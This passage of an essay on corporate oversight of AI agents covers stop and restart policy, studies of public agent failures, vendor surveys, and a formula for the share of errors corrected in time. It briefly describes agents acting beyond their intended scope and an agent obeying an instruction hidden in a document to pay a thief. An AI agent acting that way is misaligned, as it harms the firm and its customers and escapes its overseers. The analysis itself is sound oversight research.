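Klarna could expand its human service partly because outside agencies were still providing it. Siemiatkowski said that nobody lost their job when the assistant arrived, because the agencies moved the affected staff to other clients. That was good for the workers, but it meant they were no longer readily available to Klarna.

The payments company would find it much harder to take its work back. Suppose 800 new disputes arrive each day and a person needs half an hour to settle each one. A person can settle 16 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 50 people. Its ten reviewers could settle 160 a day if they stopped checking the other agents. After a ten-day stop, 6,400 disputes would be waiting. If the agents could then settle 900 a day, they would need 64 days to clear the backlog, because 800 new disputes would still arrive each day.

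A firm can easily lose this capacity when it reduces staff gradually. Fortune (2026) reports that Klarna expects to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, relying on the roughly 20% who leave each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 41% of today's employees would still be there after four years. Attrition is kinder than layoffs, but the firm doesn't choose whose knowledge it loses.

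Some of that knowledge is shared across the team, such as which merchants keep poor records, whom to call at the bank and why the refund policy has an odd exception. Staff also need working logins and case software, which a firm may have switched off to save money.

To preserve all this, the payments company could permanently leave 5% of disputes with people. That is 40 disputes a day, or the work of two and a half employees. It would give the company a core of staff who could train others. An agency contract could supply extra people in an emergency, provided they had practised on the company's systems. The disputes team could also work without its agents one day a year to find out what no longer functions.

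A fallback can be simpler than the normal service. During a stop, the company might automatically refund every dispute below $20 and have its staff handle the larger ones. Honest customers would get their money, but the company would overpay some customers and would have to end the rule before thieves learned of it.

### Who may stop agents that make money

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon took the pause as a good sign for safety, because "a well loved system was taken down for further testing" even though this slowed the company's own research. Many managers would hesitate to do the same, because a manager who stops the disputes agents has to explain an immediate backlog, while the damage from leaving them running may appear months later, possibly in another team's figures.

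In Beer's model, the directors act as System 5 and are responsible for settling this conflict. Before a fault occurs, they should decide which losses justify a stop and how much revenue the company will give up to avoid them. Otherwise the people running operations will make those decisions during an emergency, with their own targets at stake.

Telukunta and colleagues propose that algedonic alarms page an accountable executive directly. But a director paged at night may know nothing about payout queues, and if explaining them takes an hour, the agents will take another five wrong actions in that time. The directors should therefore authorise the person on duty to stop the agents first, and the alarm should notify the directors of the stop. The company should not punish anyone for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary, because if it does, the next person will wait before stopping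 the agents.

Restarting agents should be harder than stopping them. The person on duty can pause a team of agents without anyone's approval, but a restart could require evidence that staff have found the cause of the problem, and approval from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the agents' output.

Making agents easy to stop creates a new weakness. A thief who learned what triggers a pause could open hundreds of suspicious disputes to shut the system down, perhaps to delay an account freeze. The company can limit this risk by letting the person on duty pause one team at a time, and by ensuring that people can still freeze accounts when the fraud team's agents stop.

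## What is known about oversight in firms today

It is easy to work out whether the payments company has enough control capacity, because its error rates, catch rates and review times are invented. Real firms rarely publish such figures, so outsiders have to rely on reports of failures, product documentation, case studies and surveys of executives. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from these sources about which controls firms lack, but very little about how many of their agents' errors those firms catch.

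### What 62 public failures can show

Telukunta and colleagues tested their framework for governing agents with three studies of public evidence. The framework divides oversight into four layers: control of a single agent, interaction between agents, human supervision, and management of the fleet, which includes deployment, monitoring and rollback.

The first study screened 363 candidates and kept 62 failures in which an agent had planned its work and used tools. Of these, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and nearly all the rest came from companies' own accounts and researchers' disclosures. It assigned each incident a primary layer, the earliest that could have stopped it, and secondary layers for anything else that contributed. Control of a single agent was the primary layer in 52 incidents (84%), but 51 incidents (82%) involved more than one layer.

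The rule for choosing the primary layer explains much of the 84%. Suppose an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a document and sends money to a thief, and a tired reviewer approves the payment. Tighter permissions would have stopped the agent, so the case counts as a single-agent failure despite the reviewer's mistake. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge this effect. They had predicted that a material share of incidents would have interaction or human supervision as the primary layer, but only 15% did.

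Their case therefore rests on the secondary layers, where the coding is weakest. Claude Opus 4.8 coded the candidates twice, with differently worded prompts, and GPT-5.6 coded them again as a check. The first author settled all disagreements, and settling those with GPT-5.6 increased the number of incidents from 50 to 62. The two models agreed fairly well on the primary layer, scoring 0.643 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the secondary layers that either model listed for an incident, both listed an average of only 17.3%.

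The study's definitions also push its numbers up. Missing monitoring counts as a failure of the fleet layer, and after almost any accident somebody can name monitoring that would have caught it, so the finding that this layer contributed to 79% of incidents is not surprising. The study is reasonable evidence that weak supervision often accompanies a badly controlled agent, but someone else classifying the same incidents could easily get a figure far from 82%.

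Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a larger collection in *The Agent Incident Registry*. It contains 487 records of agent-related events, all checked by a second human reviewer. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects how people collected the cases, since researchers' disclosures mostly demonstrate what could go wrong. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analyses 480 cases from the AI Incident Database and likewise treats them as a sample of publicly visible failures.

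We can't calculate a failure rate from either collection, because nobody knows how many actions agents took without incident. Both collections also miss failures that attract little notice, such as the payments company's doubtful $50 refunds.

### Products for overseeing agents

In the second study, Telukunta and colleagues read the public documentation of 22 products for running agents. A product got full marks for a layer if its documentation described at least one relevant control in operational detail. Half the products got full marks for controlling single agents, 41% for running fleets and 36% for human supervision. None got full marks for interaction between agents, and only three got partial marks.

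This is the most convincing of the three studies because the result was zero even with lenient marking. Firms often combine a filter on what agents may do with a dashboard of their activity. According to the study, that combination barely helps them notice errors that spread from agent to agent.

However, a firm can control how agents interact without buying a product for it. Telukunta and colleagues list dividing agents into isolated groups as one control, and the payments company could do this with its existing permissions.

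### Why all 35 deployments scored near the bottom

The third study scored 35 companies' use of agents from case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. Each layer received a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 required evidence that the company used at least a quarter of the layer's listed controls on some of its agents. Telukunta and colleagues then combined the scores into a maturity index:

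index = 0.6 × lowest layer score + 0.4 × average of the four scores

All 35 companies had an index below 0.25, which put them in the lowest of five bands. The highest index was 0.125. Twenty-eight companies had identical scores, with 0.25 for each of three layers and zero for interaction between agents, for an index of 0.075.

All 35 companies are in the lowest band largely because none had published evidence of controls on interaction, so each scored zero on that layer. A single zero sharply lowers the index. A company with perfect scores on the other three layers would average 0.75 but have an index of 0.30, barely inside the second band. A company scoring 0.75 on each of those layers, which requires every listed control across the whole fleet and regular drills, would have an index of 0.225 and stay in the lowest band. If the 28 typical companies raised their interaction score from zero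 to 0.25, they would be exactly at the bottom of the second band.

Telukunta and colleagues weight the lowest score heavily because strength in one layer can't make up for the absence of another. This weighting makes sense for a large fleet with shared memory, where well-behaved agents can still spread errors. But it penalizes a firm too much when its agents share nothing, since there is little interaction to control.

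A bigger problem is that Telukunta and colleagues counted a capability as missing when they found no public evidence of it. Because all 35 deployments scored zero, they estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than 8.6% of comparable deployments have any control on interaction. This estimate assumes that the 35 are a random sample and that companies publish what they do.

Some organizations do appear to have controls for overseeing AI agents. Telukunta and colleagues write that they have run mechanisms for every principle in their framework, on systems at the scale of a Fortune 50 company, so such controls exist where the public can't see them. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that 17% of organizations in a March 2026 survey by EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium said they monitored interactions between agents. The true share may be lower, since executives may exaggerate, but even at 17%,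 about five in six organizations would lack this monitoring.

The other failed prediction was that human supervision would most often be the weakest layer. Instead, interaction was weakest, or tied for weakest, in all 35 deployments. Telukunta and colleagues offer their studies as support for the structure of the framework, not as precise measurements. Read that way, the studies still show little public sign that firms or their suppliers monitor agents as a group. The lack of such monitoring is how OpenAI's agents went unnoticed in July. But none of the studies measured how many faults any firm detects or corrects, so they can't show whether its control capacity is sufficient.

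### Whether firms know which agents they have

Surveys can reach firms that publish nothing, but they record only what executives believe and are willing to admit. Many of the 2026 surveys also come from companies that sell security, software or advice, and these companies benefit when firms feel unprepared.

EY, which sells audit and consulting services, surveyed 202 senior executives at US public companies worth over $1 billion for its *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (EY, 2026; Neely, 2026). Of these, 98% had a formal AI policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Almost half (47%) said their company had at some point bypassed its governance to meet a deadline.

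The research firm EMA and the security company Cequence also surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* that only 33% of these organizations limited agents to the access they needed. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 53% had an automated central inventory of agents, 18% kept one by hand and 28% had only partial visibility. EMA concluded that 47% could not reliably list their agents. This figure counts every manual list as unreliable, although a careful one could work well for a firm with ten agents.

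The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) gives a much higher figure than EY's 26%, but the two don't necessarily conflict. A firm that has just found an unregistered agent can be among the 82% and still be good at finding them.

Independent checks of AI inventories are rarer and more useful than firms' own reports. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a review in which the US Government Accountability Office examined the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies and found comprehensive data in only five. Firms that describe their own inventories as complete might do no better if they were examined the same way.

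### Why surveys disagree about incidents

The share of firms reporting an AI incident depends heavily on what the survey counts as an incident. A survey commissioned by IBM asked 3,221 executives in Europe and the Middle East, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, about any AI-related incident that had reached the board or senior leadership (Nordqvist, 2026). Economist Enterprise (2026), supported by the data security company Rubrik, asked more than 800 business decision-makers about disruptive incidents involving agents.

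| Survey | What it counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| EY | AI incidents with material negative effects | 36% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Agent-related incidents in the past year | 65% |
| EMA and Cequence | Agents acting beyond their intended scope | 65% |
| IBM, Europe and Middle East | AI incidents that reached senior leaders in the past year | 80% |
| Economist Enterprise | Disruptive agent-related incidents | 98% |

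The EMA figure comes from *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). It could include harmless events, because an agent acts out of scope even if it only reads one file it shouldn't.

*AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports an IBM survey in which 80% of executives said their organization had had an AI incident. That figure includes data exposure, security breaches and wrong decisions by any kind of AI, so it does not measure agent failures. Only 35% of the executives said their organization had agents in production, so at least 45% had an incident in an organization that was not running agents in production at the time of the survey. The responses to incidents are more informative. Among organizations where an incident had reached senior leaders, 40% reported changing their AI governance policy or framework.

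Another IBM survey, *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026), covered 2,000 technology executives in 33 places between January and April and was conducted with help from Oxford Economics. Firms reported an average of 54 agent incidents each in the previous year. About nine of these (17%) took more than four hours to contain.

IBM's reported growth implies that the average firm had about 1,200 agents. The payments company has 200 agents and makes 7,300 errors a year, so the figure of 54 probably counts only failures large enough for somebody to record. A firm with poor monitoring would record fewer. IBM also found that firms with controls built into their systems ran 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance. Firms with more money and better engineers would probably have both built-in controls and more agents, so this doesn't show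 that the controls made expansion possible.

General questions about governance are even harder to interpret. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers by the research company Vanson Bourne. A careful manager with excellent controls might well agree that they need to work better. In a Deloitte survey, about 80% of organizations lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear limits on their decisions, real-time monitoring and audit trails. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* gives the sample as 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, which is large, but the leaders were rating their own organizations.

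Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report*, which the security company Netskope distributes, found that 91% of organizations learn what an agent did only after it has acted. That would be alarming if the agent had paid a fraudster, but firms normally review refund letters after sending them.

### Official and academic evidence

Official surveys have better samples but cover agents in less detail. *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK's technology department (DSIT), draws on telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, weighted by size and sector. It found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or roughly 1% of all businesses. Among AI users, 84% reported at least some human input or checking and 2% reported none.

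The 84% figure is limited evidence of oversight because it covers all kinds of AI, and someone who glances at every tenth letter could truthfully report some checking. The interviewers also spoke to the person responsible for technology, who may not know what other staff are using. The fieldwork is more than 18 months old.

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had cyber security practices to manage the risks of AI. The share could be higher among businesses actually using AI, because those only considering it had less reason to have such practices.

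Statistical agencies mostly ask about adoption and its economic effects. ONS, the UK's statistics office, describes US surveys of how AI affects production and labour, and European surveys of how many firms use it. Academic work has a similar emphasis. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that financial firms report wider use of generative and agentic AI than of several older techniques, but wide use doesn't show whether oversight is good or bad.

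APRA, Australia's financial regulator, examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025 and concluded that their governance, risk management and assurance were not keeping pace with their adoption of AI (APRA, 2026). This finding deserves more weight than a vendor's poll, because APRA can look inside the firms it regulates and doesn't sell a remedy. But its published letter summarises common weaknesses, so customers can't use it to find out which banks have good oversight.

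Small firms are largely missing from the surveys by vendors and consultancies. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) simulates a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, a compliance consultant who works two days a month, and nobody responsible for security. The firm's agent sent unsolicited financial messages to 220 people, of whom 14 were eligible, when its instructions didn't state a task's purpose and a manager applied ordinary pressure. The simulation can't show how often this happens. A firm like that would have little chance of noticing before a customer complained.

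### What AI developers publish and other firms don't

OpenAI and Anthropic have published some results from monitoring their own agents. Outsiders would most want to know how much these monitors miss, but even OpenAI could not say how much its own monitor missed.

Ordinary firms publish far less about how they oversee AI. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) examines regulatory filings by 100 of the largest US money managers. Of these, 75 disclosed that they used AI. Only 24 of the 75 disclosed a formal governance policy, and having a policy does not show how well oversight works.

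The developers' figures are a poor substitute for this missing evidence. AI developers can run their best models as monitors, employ people who study misbehaviour, and retrain a model that causes trouble. A bank that rents its models can do little of this. But a bank's agents mostly do more predictable work, which is easier to limit in advance.

### What an outsider would need to see

An error gets corrected only if it passes through every step of the oversight process. The monitor has to read the action and flag it, a person has to open the alert and recognise the error, and the firm has to act while correction is still possible. The share of errors corrected in time is

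coverage × monitor's catch rate × share of alerts examined × reviewers' recognition rate × share corrected in time

Each rate applies only to the errors that got through the step before. The table gives possible values for the payments company.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare monitored agents with all logins | 95% |
| Monitor's catch rate | Plant errors among agents' actions | 90% |
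| Share of alerts examined | Count alerts opened and unopened | 100% |
| Reviewers' recognition rate | Plant errors among alerts | 70% |
| Corrected in time | Check records of reversals and run drills | 80% |

The product of the five rates is only 48%, though each looks respectable on its own. The company would therefore correct fewer than ten of the 20 errors a day in time. If it published only the monitor's 90% catch rate, an outsider might assume that two errors a day got through, when the actual number is more than ten.

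An auditor could test the whole process by planting 100 errors and counting how many the company corrects in time. If it corrected 48, the true correction rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between 38% and 58%. That is precise enough to distinguish good oversight from bad, and an outsider would learn more from it than from any of the surveys. Someone outside the monitoring team should choose the errors, and some should involve several agents, such as a false change of bank details by one agent followed by a payment from another. Those errors would test the company's control of interaction between agents, for which Telukunta and colleagues found no public evidence.

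To measure drift, which planted errors don't capture, the company would need to publish how often its agents' decisions differ from those its reviewers make independently. An outsider would also need the number of agents and consequential actions in each period, how long it takes to stop the agents in drills, and the share of actions that are irreversible. If the catch rate falls as the number of actions rises, the agents' work is growing faster than the company's ability to oversee it.

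Firms could improve all these figures by counting fewer things as errors, so comparing firms requires shared definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes monitoring guidelines and a template for reporting incidents as a starting point.

Firms also have good reason not to publish everything, since thieves could use a list of catch rates for each type of fraud to choose which type to try. Firms could publish the overall rate and give the details to a regulator. APRA already examines banks' use of AI, and the UK's financial regulator and the Bank of England are running a new survey of AI in finance, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. They could ask each firm how many planted errors it corrected in its last test and who planted them.
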